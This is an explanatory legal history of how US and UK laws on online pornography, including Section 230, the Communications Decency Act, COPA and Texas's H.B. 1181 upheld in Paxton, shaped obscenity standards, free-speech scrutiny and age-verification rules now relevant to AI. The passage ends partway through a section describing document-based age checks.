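# How Legal Fights over Online Pornography Shaped the Rules for AI

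## The 1996 law on internet indecency and the immunity passed with it

Since 1996, lawmakers in the United States and the United Kingdom have repeatedly passed laws to keep children away from online pornography. American courts blocked the first ones and a British government abandoned another before it took effect, but newer versions are now in force in both countries. Through these disputes, legislators and judges worked out most of the legal tools that governments now apply to artificial intelligence: a rule on when an online service is legally responsible for what appears on it, definitions of the sexual material that a state may keep from minors, methods of checking a user's age, and the standards courts use to weigh these measures against free speech. All of them bear on a company whose chatbot writes a sexual story for a fourteen-year-old.

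Congress passed the Communications Decency Act as part of the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The Decency Act contained two measures that were in tension. One made it a crime to put "indecent" material where minors could see it online, and the Supreme Court struck it down in 1997. The other, Section 230, is still law and frees online services from most liability for what other people post on them. Congress wanted Section 230 because of two libel suits unrelated to pornography.

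### CompuServe and Prodigy

In the early 1990s many Americans went online by dialling into a subscription service such as CompuServe or Prodigy, where they read newsletters and left messages on bulletin boards. The victim of a defamatory message could sue its author, but the author might be anonymous or broke, while the service was easy to identify and had money. Whether the service was also liable depended on an old distinction in defamation law between publishers and distributors. A publisher, such as a newspaper, is liable for a libel as if it had written the words itself. A distributor, such as a bookshop or a library, is liable only if it knew or had reason to know about the libel.

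A federal court in New York applied that distinction to CompuServe in 1991, in *Cubby v. CompuServe*. (The opinion appears in *Too Much Speech or Not Enough?*, a set of course readings on internet law.) CompuServe offered more than 150 forums and had hired an outside firm to run the one on journalism. That firm had contracted for Rumorville, a daily newsletter about the broadcasting business. The makers of a rival product, Skuttlebut, sued over several remarks in Rumorville, including one that called Skuttlebut a "new start-up scam". Rumorville's publisher loaded each issue straight onto CompuServe's computers, where subscribers could read it at once, so CompuServe had no chance to review it first. The judge compared the company to a newsstand and ruled in its favor because the plaintiffs had no evidence that it knew or should have known of the remarks.

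The judge relied on *Smith v. California*, a 1959 Supreme Court decision about a bookseller and an obscene book, so the rule that protected CompuServe from liability for newsletter gossip came from a dispute over sexual material. A local ordinance had made the bookseller liable for having the book in his shop whether or not he knew what was in it. The Supreme Court struck down the ordinance because it demanded "so near an approach to omniscience", and because a bookseller who could stock only what he had inspected himself would stock very little.

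Prodigy, by contrast, marketed itself to families and compared its standards to those of a responsible newspaper. Its software scanned every posting for offensive language, and "Board Leaders" enforced content guidelines with an emergency delete function. In October 1994 an unidentified user wrote on Money Talk, Prodigy's financial board, that a share offering by the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont was a "major criminal fraud". The firm sued for an amount that members of Congress later put at $200 million. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Stuart Ain of the Supreme Court of New York, which is a trial court despite its name, held that Prodigy was a publisher. Prodigy objected that nobody could read 60,000 messages a day. Ain replied that the company had made a "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control", and had to accept the liability that came with it.

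Ain did not think he was contradicting the earlier case. He wrote that he fully agreed with *Cubby* and that bulletin boards should generally count as bookshops do; Prodigy's own policies and staffing had made it an exception. He also considered the obvious worry, that services would now stop moderating, and dismissed it on the ground that customers who wanted a family service would pay enough to cover the extra risk. His ruling was a narrow one in any case. It settled that Prodigy was a publisher and that the Board Leader was its agent, and left open whether the posts were libellous at all. (They may well not have been. A court later convicted the firm's founder, Jordan Belfort, of securities fraud, and Leonardo DiCaprio played him in *The Wolf of Wall Street*.)

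CompuServe and Prodigy differed mainly in who moderated their forums and how prominently they advertised it, not in whether anyone did. CompuServe's contractor was responsible for reviewing and deleting forum material under CompuServe's own standards, a fact that Ain himself found interesting. Cox (2020), a history by the former California congressman Christopher Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, therefore draws the contrast a little too sharply when it presents CompuServe as a place where "anything goes" and Prodigy as the service that tried. Still, a cautious lawyer in 1995 would have concluded that screening content could increase a company's legal risk, because the software Prodigy had installed to keep obscenity away from its subscribers' children had become evidence against it.

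A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and this one might have been corrected on appeal, but Congress did not wait for that. It already had the internet on its agenda for a different reason.

### Two answers in one act

In February 1995, Senator James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, introduced a bill to combat online pornography with criminal penalties. The original version set jail terms and fines for anyone who posted an indecent comment or image that a person under 18 could view, and for whoever transmitted it. Cox, who opposed the bill, describes how Exon lobbied fellow senators with a "blue book" of several hundred lewd pictures, downloaded and printed in colour. On June 14, 1995, after a short televised debate and no hearings, the Senate voted 84 to 16 to attach an amended version to its telecommunications bill.

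Exon's amendments had softened the bill by adding several defences for online services, and the Justice Department complained that the new text would make it harder to prosecute a provider that knowingly profited from obscenity. The two main offences in the enacted law were knowingly transmitting "obscene or indecent" messages to a minor, and knowingly sending or displaying "patently offensive" messages in a way that made them available to a minor. Defendants who had restricted access by requiring certain kinds of age proof, such as a credit card, had an affirmative defence, which they had to prove themselves after being charged.

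In the House, Cox and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, instead wanted parents to do the filtering, using software that companies would build once the law stopped punishing them for it. The House debated their amendment on August 4, 1995 (Congressional Record, 1995). Cox compared the two New York rulings, called the result "backward", and said he wanted Prodigy, CompuServe and similar companies to do everything possible to help parents control what their children saw. Wyden had brought filtering programs to show that families could already buy them in shops. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, compared Exon's approach to holding the mailman liable for what is inside a plain brown envelope. Nobody claimed the time set aside for opponents, and the amendment passed 420 to 4.

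Cox calls this a rebuke to Exon and writes that the House then passed its telecommunications bill without Exon's measure. At most, that is true of Exon's own wording. *House Adopts Exon-Like Speech Crimes, Also Adopts Cox/Wyden Amendment* (1995), an alert the American Civil Liberties Union sent out the same day, reports that at 9:10 that morning the House adopted a large package of changes that included new speech crimes much like Exon's. At 11:58 it adopted Cox-Wyden, which left those crimes alone. The package also contained a great deal of telephone and cable law, so the vote for it is weak evidence that members liked the speech crimes. But the House passed both criminal penalties and immunity that morning, rather than rejecting one in favour of the other.

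The conference committee that merged the House and Senate bills kept both Exon's indecency ban and Cox's amendment, which became Section 230. According to Cox, the Senate's negotiators would accept his amendment only if Exon's was included, because 84 senators had voted for Exon's and none of them wanted to explain a retreat on pornography. President Clinton signed the act in February 1996, but he objected to the indecency provisions and predicted that courts would find them unconstitutional. The Supreme Court struck them down the next year in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* because the ban suppressed a large amount of speech that adults have a right to exchange. Nobody in that case had challenged Section 230, so it remained in force.

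### What Section 230 provides

The official text is in the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. Two short paragraphs provide most of the immunity.

Under the first, (c)(1), no provider or user of an "interactive computer service" counts as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". An interactive computer service is, roughly, anything that lets many users reach a server, and courts have applied the term to search engines, social networks, online shops and library computers. An information content provider is whoever is "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. *Section 230* (Brannon and Holmes, 2024) points out that one company can be both, and then the question is whether it developed the content the plaintiff is suing over. A common example is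 a newspaper website with a comment section, where the paper is responsible for its articles and readers are responsible for their comments.

Under the second paragraph, (c)(2), a service is not liable for voluntarily restricting, in good faith, material that it considers "obscene, lewd, lascivious, filthy, excessively violent, harassing, or otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. It is also not liable for giving others the technical means to restrict such material, which protects the makers of parental filters.

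Under these rules, the Prodigy case would have been decided the other way. Prodigy did not write the posts about Stratton Oakmont, so under (c)(1) it would not be treated as their publisher, even though it deleted other posts. If a user sued Prodigy for deleting content, it could rely on (c)(2). Courts have since read (c)(1) to cover decisions to remove content as well as decisions to leave it up, which makes it much more powerful than (c)(2).

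The immunity does not affect federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law, and since 2018 it has not blocked certain claims and charges over sex trafficking. States may enforce laws consistent with it.

The negotiators changed the text that Cox had offered in August 1995. The August version denied publisher status for information from "an" information content provider. The final version changed "an" to "another", which makes it plain that the shield covers other people's material and not a company's own. The final version also expressly bars liability under any inconsistent state law, which the August text had left to inference. It omits a clause that would have forbidden the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephones, to regulate the internet at all. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had questioned that clause in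 the debate.

People still disagree about whether the immunity depended on Exon's provisions. Cox attributes to Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, the argument that Congress granted companies immunity in a bargain that also included Exon's criminal liability, so the immunity lost its justification when the Supreme Court struck that liability down. Cox rejects this argument, and he is convincing about the origin of his amendment. He wrote it as an alternative to Exon's bill, and Wyden told the House that it stood in sharp contrast to the Senate's approach. Cox is less convincing that the two were unrelated by the end, since he himself calls the final deal logrolling. Section 230 also suggests a connection, because it expressly preserves enforcement of section 223 of the same act, where Congress put Exon's offences. This evidence is not decisive, because section 223 already existed.

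In a footnote to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that Congress had recognised in 1996 that filtering was a young technology and that companies trying it ran a serious legal risk, as *Stratton Oakmont* had shown. It passed Section 230 "to spur the development and use of filtering technology" for the benefit of parents. Read that way, the immunity was a child-protection measure from the start, meant to encourage services to protect children while Exon's ban threatened them with punishment. Once the ban was gone, American law allowed services to protect children but required almost nothing of them. The one duty in Section 230, which Congress added in 1998, is to tell new customers that parental-control products exist.

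### Which sexual material the law can reach

Exon's ban failed partly because of the word "indecent", and the drafters of every later law have chosen their words with that failure in mind. There are three categories to distinguish, from narrow to broad.

Obscenity is sexual material that a state may ban even for adults. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), material is obscene only if it meets all three parts of a test. First, the average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" (roughly, shameful or morbid) interest in sex. Second, the work shows, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines. Third, the work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A film made to train surgeons has scientific value, so it cannot be obscene even if a jury finds it offensive.

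Material harmful to minors is a wider category than obscenity. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld a conviction for selling a pornographic magazine to a 16-year-old, even though adults were free to buy it. The Court reasoned that a state may judge obscenity from a child's perspective when the buyer is a child. Lawyers now combine *Ginsberg* with the later *Miller* test, asking whether the material is prurient for minors, patently offensive for minors, and without serious value for minors. But the Court had already held in *Butler v. Michigan* (1957) that a state may not ban material for adults merely because it is unsuitable for children.

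There is no such test for indecency, the term in Exon's law. It covers many kinds of sexual or offensive speech, including frank advice about safe sex, and adults have a constitutional right to nearly all of it. Representative Nancy Pelosi, a California Democrat, warned that the ban would chill serious discussion of HIV, and the Supreme Court agreed that "indecent" and "patently offensive" covered a good deal of educational material that was not pornographic.

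### How hard a court looks

Even when a law's definition is well drafted, whether the law survives a court challenge depends largely on the level of scrutiny, which is how strictly a court tests a law that affects speech. There are three levels.

Courts normally apply strict scrutiny when a law targets speech because of its content. The government must show that the law is the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest, and it usually fails. In 2011, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. California had borrowed the *Ginsberg* formula, but the Court refused to extend it from sex to violence, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) explains.

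Intermediate scrutiny normally applies when a law burdens speech for reasons unrelated to the speech's message. The law must advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, but it need not be the least restrictive option available. New York City's control of concert volume in Central Park, which was meant to limit noise regardless of what the bands sang, passed this test in 1989.

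Rational-basis review is the minimum test that any law must pass. A court upholds the law if it can conceive of any reasonable set of facts to justify it. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *Ginsberg* under roughly this test, because minors had no right to buy the magazine.

The choice between strict and intermediate scrutiny can by itself decide a case about age checks. If a state orders pornography sites to check identity documents, the sites may argue that filtering software on a child's tablet would work as well without intruding on adults. The state must disprove that argument to win under strict scrutiny, but it can concede the argument and still win under intermediate scrutiny.

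### The laws that followed

- 1998: Congress replaces the indecency ban with the Child Online Protection Act (COPA), which covers only commercial web material that is harmful to minors. Courts block it.
- 2017: The UK Parliament passes the Digital Economy Act, including a duty on commercial pornography sites to check ages. Ministers later abandon that part.
- 2022: Louisiana requires pornography sites to verify that their visitors are adults, and other US states soon copy it.
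- 2023: Texas passes its version, H.B. 1181. The UK passes the Online Safety Act, which places duties on online services and puts a regulator in charge of enforcing them.
- 2025: In *Paxton*, the Supreme Court applies intermediate scrutiny to the Texas law and upholds it by six votes to three.
- 2025 and 2026: US states pass laws on companion chatbots, AI systems able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations.

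## How the Supreme Court went from rejecting to allowing age checks

The Communications Decency Act, the Child Online Protection Act (COPA) and Texas's H.B. 1181 all gave websites a reason to check their visitors' ages. The Supreme Court ruled against the Decency Act in 1997 and against COPA in 2004, then upheld the Texas law in 2025. Part of the change came from better drafting and better technology. The rest came from six justices adopting a reading of the two earlier cases that the other three thought plainly wrong.

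### The indecency ban and its unusable defences

The ACLU and 19 other organisations sued as soon as President Clinton signed the Decency Act, and nearly 30 more plaintiffs followed with a second suit. Three federal judges in Philadelphia blocked the indecency provisions in 1996. They also wrote long findings of fact about how the internet worked, most of which both sides had agreed on. The Supreme Court, in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), upheld their decision and relied heavily on those findings. (An edited text of the opinion is online as Teaching American History's *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*.)

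The government's main precedent was *Ginsberg*, the 1968 case about selling a pornographic magazine to a 16-year-old. The government argued that if New York could punish that shopkeeper, Congress could punish people who sent indecent material to children online. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for seven justices, thought the New York law was much narrower. *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (Eidelman, 2025), an article by one of the lawyers who later challenged the Texas law, lists the four differences Stevens relied on. New York let parents buy the magazine for their children, regulated only sales, covered only material without redeeming social importance for minors, and treated 17-year-olds as adults. The Decency Act had none of these limits, and it applied to individuals and nonprofit groups as well as pornographers, with a penalty of up to two years in prison for each violation.

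The Act did not define "indecent" either. Its other term, "patently offensive", came from the *Miller* test for obscenity, so the government argued that it could not be too vague. Stevens replied that the phrase is only one of *Miller*'s three parts, and that the other two do much to limit what counts as obscene. The three parts together can be clear enough even if none would be clear alone. Under the Act, he wrote, a speaker could not be confident that a serious discussion of birth control, homosexuality or prison rape was legal. The Act also judged offensiveness by community standards. Because a web page reaches every community, the most easily offended one would in effect have set the rule for the country.

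The government argued that the Act left adults free to talk to each other because it punished only people who knew a minor would receive the message. But anyone writing to a chat group of a hundred people knows that one of them is probably under 18. An opponent of the discussion could also make it a crime to continue by logging on and announcing that his 17-year-old was reading along.

That left the Act's two affirmative defences. One protected people who had taken good-faith, reasonable, effective and appropriate steps to keep minors out. The government suggested that speakers could tag their indecent messages so that software could block them. No such software existed, and senders could not have known whether recipients had turned it on, so speakers could not rely on proving that a tag was "effective".

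The other defence was for people who required a verified credit card, a debit account, an adult access code or an adult identification number. The trial judges had found that the internet of 1996 offered no effective way to learn the age of someone using email, newsgroups or chat rooms. A website could verify a card only during a sale or by paying a verification agency. According to the findings reprinted in *Unprotected Categories*, a textbook chapter on obscenity, the cost would have forced many noncommercial sites to shut down, and adults without a card would have lost access. The government also produced no evidence that these methods stopped minors from posing as adults.

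Many commercial pornography sites already took credit cards or issued passwords, and Stevens accepted that a duty to check ages would leave them relatively unaffected. The Court found in 1997 that most of the other people whom the Act threatened with prison were unable to check ages, but it did not find that pornographers were.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist, agreed with much of the result but saw the Act as an attempt to create "adult zones" online. Precedent allowed such zones, she wrote, but parts of the Act did not follow the form it had approved. The Court removed only the words "or indecent" from the ban on sending such material to minors. It left the ban on sending them obscenity in force because the government may ban obscenity altogether.

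### COPA's ten years in court

COPA became law on October 21, 1998, and its drafters had clearly studied *Reno*. They replaced the ban on indecency with one on material "harmful to minors", defined by the *Miller* test as adjusted for children. They defined minors as people under 17 rather than under 18, left out email and chat rooms, and covered only people who posted on the web "for commercial purposes". Violators faced up to six months in prison and a fine of up to $50,000, plus up to $50,000 a day for intentional violations. As in the 1996 law, checking ages was an affirmative defence. A publisher could escape conviction by showing that it had required a credit card, debit account, access code or adult identification number, accepted a digital certificate that verified age, or used any other reasonable measure that technology allowed.

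The limit to commercial sites was looser than it sounds, because a publisher was commercial if it regularly posted such material hoping to make a profit, even if it never made one and had other lines of business. The ACLU and others sued the next day, and by 2008 the plaintiffs included the magazine Salon, Powell's Bookstores, Urban Dictionary, the sex columnist Dan Savage and a condom shop called Condomania. The last appeals ruling in the case, reproduced in the Department of Justice's *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, recounts what followed. (The case changed its name with each new attorney general, from Reno to Ashcroft to Gonzales to Mukasey.)

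Judge Lowell Reed, in Philadelphia, blocked COPA in February 1999 until he could hold a trial. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld his order in 2000 for a different reason, that judging web pages by community standards made the law too broad. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that this reason was not enough on its own to invalidate the law and sent the case back. The Third Circuit ruled against the law again in 2003, on many more grounds, and the government appealed again.

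In June 2004 the Supreme Court decided *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy, joined by Thomas among others, did not address most of the Third Circuit's grounds and asked only whether the government had shown that nothing less restrictive would work as well. His alternative was filtering software, which parents could install on their own computers. Adults without children could then read whatever they liked without identifying themselves or giving a card number, and publishing the material would not be a crime.

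Kennedy also thought filters might work better. One witness had estimated that 40 per cent of the material came from abroad, where COPA would not stop it, and more publishers might move there. Filters could cover email as well as the web, and minors with their own credit cards could get past card checks. A commission created by COPA had reached a similar view. It scored server-based filters at 7.4 for effectiveness and filters on the user's own computer at 6.5, against 5.9 for independent adult-ID services and 5.5 for card checks. Filters made mistakes, but the government had the burden of proof and had given the trial court no evidence of how often they did.

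Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with O'Connor and Rehnquist, answered that filters were not an alternative to the law. Congress had acted because children were still seeing pornography in 1998, when parents could already buy filters. He wrote that doing nothing is always less restrictive than doing something. Filters missed some pornography, blocked harmless pages and cost about $40. They also depended on parents being around to supervise, and more than 28 million school-age children had both parents, or their only parent, in the workforce. An age check cost a website 15 to 20 cents per card or password on file. Breyer also quoted the head of the pornography industry's trade association, the Free Speech Coalition, who had told Congress in 1998 that the proposed safeguards were "effective and appropriate".

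Breyer was right that the useful comparison is between filters alone and filters plus age checks. Kennedy replied that almost any restriction on speech could pass such a test, since almost any restriction adds some protection. If that is the danger, the government's evidence matters a great deal, and in 2004 the government had hardly any.

The majority had two other reasons for leaving the law blocked. First, an affirmative defence helps only someone who has already been charged. Stevens, concurring, noted that a publisher who put everything behind an age screen could still be prosecuted and have to prove its innocence at trial, and Kennedy feared that many would censor themselves rather than risk trial. Second, Reed's findings were more than five years old. The number of internet hosts had grown from 36.7 million to 233.1 million since mid-1998, and Congress had passed two more child-protection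 laws, one against misleading domain names and one creating a children's zone under the .us address. The Court sent the case back for a trial on current facts and said that COPA might still prove to be the least restrictive means.

*Ashcroft v. ACLU II* (2004), an essay in the Cato Institute's annual review of the Court, predicted that the Supreme Court would almost certainly rule on COPA a third time, but it never did. After a trial without a jury, Reed found in March 2007 that filters were less restrictive and more effective than the law, as Stanford CIS (2008) reports, and he permanently blocked it. The Third Circuit upheld his decision in July 2008. The government had argued that Congress could use both filters and COPA, like a belt and suspenders. According to JURIST's *Third Circuit enjoins enforcement of age verification law for adult websites* (2008), the judges answered that if filters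 work at least as well as COPA, the government may not prosecute people for failing to comply with it.

In January 2009, more than ten years after Congress passed COPA, the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal. The government had never enforced the law.

### Texas makes the check a duty

The Supreme Court did not rule on another law of this kind until 2025, by which time the age check had taken a different legal form. Texas enacted H.B. 1181 in June 2023 with a single opposing vote in the legislature. The law applies to any commercial entity that knowingly and intentionally publishes a website on which more than one-third of the material is "sexual material harmful to minors," a term defined much as in COPA. Search engines are exempt. Social networks are not, but few reach the one-third threshold.

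A covered site must verify that each visitor is at least 18, either itself or through another company. It may check government-issued identification or "transactional data", such as job or mortgage records. The law also allows a digital ID, which Texas did not yet issue. Violations carry no prison time, and only the state attorney general can enforce the law, by seeking an injunction and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each day of violation, plus up to $250,000 if any minor gains access as a result.

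| | Communications Decency Act (1996) | COPA (1998) | Texas H.B. 1181 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Anyone online, including individuals and nonprofits | Commercial publishers on the web | Commercial websites with more than one-third covered material |
| What content | Indecent or patently offensive messages available to under-18s | Material harmful to minors under 17 | Sexual material harmful to minors under 18 |
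| Role of the age check | Affirmative defence | Affirmative defence | Legal duty; the state must prove that a site failed to check |
| Sanction | Up to two years in prison per violation | Up to six months in prison and a $50,000 fine, more if intentional | Civil penalties of up to $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if minors gain access |
| Outcome | Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions in 1997 | Courts blocked it from 1999 and the case ended in 2009; never enforced | Supreme Court upheld the age check in 2025 |

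In 1996 and 1998, Congress made it a crime to publish the material but allowed age checks as a defence. Texas's H.B. 1181 permits publication and punishes sites that fail to check ages. A pornography site that wants to avoid trouble would check every visitor under either H.B. 1181 or COPA, the 1998 law, but its position in court is much better under the Texas law. Under COPA, a prosecutor could have charged even a site that asked every visitor for a passport, because an indictment need not anticipate defences, and the site would have had to prove its diligence. In Texas, the attorney general must allege and prove that the site did not check.

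The Free Speech Coalition, several companies that run pornography sites and a performer sued before the law took effect. They brought a facial challenge, asking the court to strike down the whole law and not just one application of it. The trial judge thought the law too much like COPA, applied strict scrutiny, and blocked it because parental filters would be less restrictive. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, applied rational-basis review and upheld the age check, reasoning that minors have no right to the material. Both courts struck down a separate requirement to post health warnings, one of which called pornography "potentially biologically addictive", and that part did not reach the Supreme Court. Thomas, writing for the Supreme Court in *Paxton*, said neither side had the right standard and chose intermediate scrutiny.

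### From a child's lack of a right to an adult's duty to prove his age

Thomas began with a state's power, recognised in *Ginsberg*, to keep minors from sexual material that is obscene from their perspective. No one disputed that power. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, called the state's interest compelling and agreed that this material can do children great harm. The parties disagreed about which minors the Texas definition refers to, since far more is obscene for a toddler than for a 17-year-old. Thomas did not settle that question, but he doubted that a small child has any "prurient interest" to appeal to, and he thought the law could not conceivably cover a PG-13 or R-rated film.

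Thomas then reasoned that if a state may exclude minors, it may also use ordinary means to find out who is a minor. Texas asks for proof of age from people who want alcohol, tobacco, a lottery ticket, a tattoo or fireworks, and also from people who want to vote, marry or get a handgun licence. A shop clerk can hardly tell a 16-year-old from a 17-year-old by looking, and a website cannot see its visitors. Most states already require age checks when a shop sells sexual material, and the challengers conceded that those rules were almost surely constitutional. Thomas concluded that nobody, "adult or child", has a First Amendment right to see this material without first proving their age.

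Kagan accepted that a state may sometimes require proof of age, but denied that it may do so automatically. Adults have a constitutional right to this speech, she wrote, but not to liquor, lottery tickets or fireworks, so a state must justify any burden it places on their access to the speech. Thomas had avoided this problem by defining the right as one to view the material after an age check, which meant that the check took nothing away from adults. Kagan called this "convenient, if altogether circular".

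Her list left out voting, marriage and owning a gun, which are harder examples because they are also rights. They show that requiring proof of age does not always violate a right, but none of them creates a record of what a person reads or watches. Kagan contrasted online checks with showing ID to a club bouncer, who forgets it. An online check means giving information about oneself and one's viewing habits to a website that might sell it, lose it to hackers or be subpoenaed for it. Thomas answered that the sites and the companies they hire have every incentive to reassure their users, and that the stigma of pornography has never exempted the industry from regulation. That incentive is a weak safeguard, and the majority pointed to nothing stronger.

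The evidence from *Ginsberg* is also weaker than Thomas claimed. He described the New York law as requiring age verification because a seller who mistook a minor for an adult could plead an honest mistake only if he had made a reasonable attempt to learn the buyer's age. But that too was a defence, so a New York shopkeeper who never asked anyone's age and sold only to adults did not break the law, whereas a Texas website that did the same would be breaking it.

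If adults have no right to avoid the age check, any burden on them is a side effect of regulating minors. Thomas called that burden "incidental" and modeled his reasoning on *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 case about a man who burned his draft card in protest. The Court upheld his conviction under intermediate scrutiny because the law banned destroying draft cards for any reason and affected protest only incidentally. Similarly, Thomas wrote, the Texas law directly regulates getting the material without an age check, which is unprotected, and only incidentally burdens adults' viewing of it, which is protected.

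The majority's reliance on *O'Brien* is the weakest part of its opinion. Kagan pointed out that the later cases applying *O'Brien* involved rules against sleeping in parks, re-entering military bases and appearing naked in public, which applied whether or not people were expressing anything. H.B. 1181 applies to a website only because of what it publishes. The majority admitted that the law depends on content but replied that laws against fraud and defamation do too. But fraud is unprotected no matter who hears it, and most of what H.B. 1181 covers is lawful for adults. Thomas therefore had to treat the material as "partially" protected, a category Kagan said she could find nowhere else in First Amendment law.

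Eidelman also points out that if adults had no right to view the material without an age check, the First Amendment would have nothing to protect, and rational-basis review would be enough. But Thomas conceded that the check burdens an adult's right, and he kept intermediate scrutiny to guard against states using age checks to suppress pornography altogether. Texas had also admitted that it could not demand an affidavit from a visitor's biological parent. Adults therefore have a right to avoid some age checks, but Thomas wrote little about which ones.

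The law easily passed intermediate scrutiny. Under that standard, a state can require age checks even if filters, or blocking by internet providers unless a household opts out, would work as well or better. The argument about filters had defeated COPA in 2004 and again in 2008, but it was now irrelevant. The law could also stand even though children could still find pornography through search engines and social networks, because a state need not solve a whole problem at once. The law relied on age-check methods that pornography sites, online casinos and car-rental firms already used.

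### Whether the earlier laws were bans

The challengers' best argument was that the Court had already decided the question. Kagan cited four precedents in which Congress had tried to protect children from sexual speech in a way that also affected adults. They concerned telephone sex lines, cable television, the Decency Act and COPA, and the Court had applied strict scrutiny in all four. Thomas answered that those four laws were bans, while H.B. 1181 only imposes a burden, and that the Court had never decided which test applies to a burden of this kind.

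He has a strong case on the telephone law, which prohibited indecent messages completely, and a fair one on the Decency Act. Stevens himself had compared the Act to the telephone ban. Most of the people the Act covered had no practical way to use the age-check defence, so they could obey only by not publishing indecent material.

COPA is harder to fit into this account because it covered commercial web publishers, who could check ages, and many of them did. Thomas relied on the fact that checking ages was only a defence under COPA, so the law forbade publication even by a site that checked everyone. Kagan thought the difference between a defence and an element of the offence amounted to "a smidge", which would matter only when a jury found the evidence on age checks evenly balanced. She understated the difference. Kennedy and Stevens both worried in 2004 that publishers would have to face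 a criminal trial before they could use their defence, and H.B. 1181 largely removes that worry.

But it was not the main reason for the 2004 decision. Kennedy compared COPA with filters and held that filters were better for adults, who would not have to identify themselves or hand over card details. That reasoning makes sense only if he was weighing the burden of an age check, which H.B. 1181 also imposes, rather than a ban on speech between adults. On this point the dissenters read *Ashcroft* better, even though Thomas had joined that opinion and Kagan was not yet on the Court.

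Thomas also answered that nobody had argued about the level of scrutiny in 2004, because the government conceded that strict scrutiny applied. Kagan said the government conceded this because it had asked for a gentler test in the three previous cases and lost each time. The justices also knew about the issue, since Justice Antonin Scalia dissented in 2004 because he thought strict scrutiny was the wrong test for commercial pornography.

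The cable case, *United States v. Playboy* (2000), is a further problem for the majority. That law confined sexual programming on certain channels to the hours between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The justices said that this was not a complete ban, but that burdens based on content must pass the same test as bans. Thomas called that statement unnecessary to the decision, and added that the programming was merely "indecent", a category with more constitutional protection than material harmful to minors. In a footnote he accepted that bans and burdens get the same scrutiny when speech is fully protected. The Congressional Research Service says this new distinction could affect free-speech law generally, because judges may now have to ask, for each law, whether the speech is protected, unprotected or a mixture.

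Thomas also argued that the internet had changed. In 1999 two in five American households had internet access, mostly over slow telephone lines, while by 2024 about 95 per cent of teenagers had a smartphone. Pornhub, one of the sites involved in the case, added 1.36 million hours of video in 2019 alone. Kagan agreed that these changes matter, but only to whether a law passes strict scrutiny. In *Ashcroft*, the Court had likewise kept strict scrutiny and sent the case back for a fresh look at the facts about technology.

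The majority also gave a practical reason for not applying strict scrutiny. Thomas wrote that in speech cases the Court had found only one law that triggered strict scrutiny and survived it, a ban on aid to foreign terrorist groups. He argued that applying the test to age checks would threaten the age-check rules for shops, which everyone accepts, and that upholding those rules anyway would weaken the test in other cases. Kagan objected that the majority had started from the result it wanted and chosen the standard to fit. She said a carefully drafted age-check law might well survive strict scrutiny, and that H.B. 1181 itself could if filters proved less effective.

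The two sides may therefore have been closer on the outcome than on the method. Strict scrutiny would also have required Texas to show that no equally effective system burdened adults less. The challengers said, for example, that the law did not let sites estimate age by face scan, which they considered less intrusive than checking an identity document. Texas said the law allowed this. Thomas saw no need to settle the dispute, because a state that faces only intermediate scrutiny may choose the more intrusive method.

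### How far the reasoning goes

Most critics of the ruling expect its reach to stay narrow. Eidelman, who lost the case and has an interest in reading it narrowly, argues that its logic applies only where adults have a right to speech that minors lack, and that sexual material is the only such speech. A *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case (2025) says that the Court departed from clear precedent but agrees about the limits. It gives the example of a state that requires proof of age for violent video games. Minors have a right to those games, as the Court held in 2011, so the state could not justify an age check as a way to exclude them. The comment also notes that in the 1970s and 1980s the Court let cities restrict where adult cinemas could open, on the theory that the restrictions targeted nearby crime rather than the films. Scholars feared that this theory would ruin the rule against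 content-based laws, but it has stayed confined to sexual material.

The Congressional Research Service is less sure, observing that *Paxton* might mean only that intermediate scrutiny applies to age checks for material obscene for minors. Read more broadly, the ruling might let a state burden protected speech whenever its law aims at unprotected speech. The Service also points to the majority's use of nineteenth-century statutes, because Scalia had written in the video-game case that California might have done better if there had been a long tradition of restricting violent material for children.

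Even for pornography, *Paxton* did not approve every use of the law. Because the plaintiffs had challenged H.B. 1181 as a whole, they had to show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed its lawful ones, and the Court said they had not tried. It did not decide whether a site that is one-third pornography can be required to check the ages of visitors to the other two-thirds as well. Thomas assumed for argument's sake that this requirement would be unconstitutional, so such a site could still bring its own challenge.

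## How an age check works and how often it is wrong

After *Paxton*, a state may order pornography sites to use an intrusive age check even if a gentler one would work as well. So it matters what each kind of check requires of users, what data about them gets stored and how often the check is wrong. A check can wrongly admit a child or turn away an adult, and tuning a system to make one error less common usually makes the other more common.

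### Documents and payment cards

The strictest common method is age verification with an identity document. The user photographs a driving licence or passport and takes a selfie, often a short video. Software reads the date of birth, looks for signs of forgery and compares the face on the document with the selfie. Many systems add a liveness test, such as asking the user to turn their head, to catch someone holding up a photo of a parent.

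The website normally hires a specialist firm to check ages, and needs to learn only that the visitor is over 18. But the firm handles the visitor's name, address, licence number and face, and may keep them. A child can still pass by using a similar-looking sibling's licence or a good forgery, or by feeding the software a doctored video in place of the camera's picture. Adults without a current identity document cannot pass.

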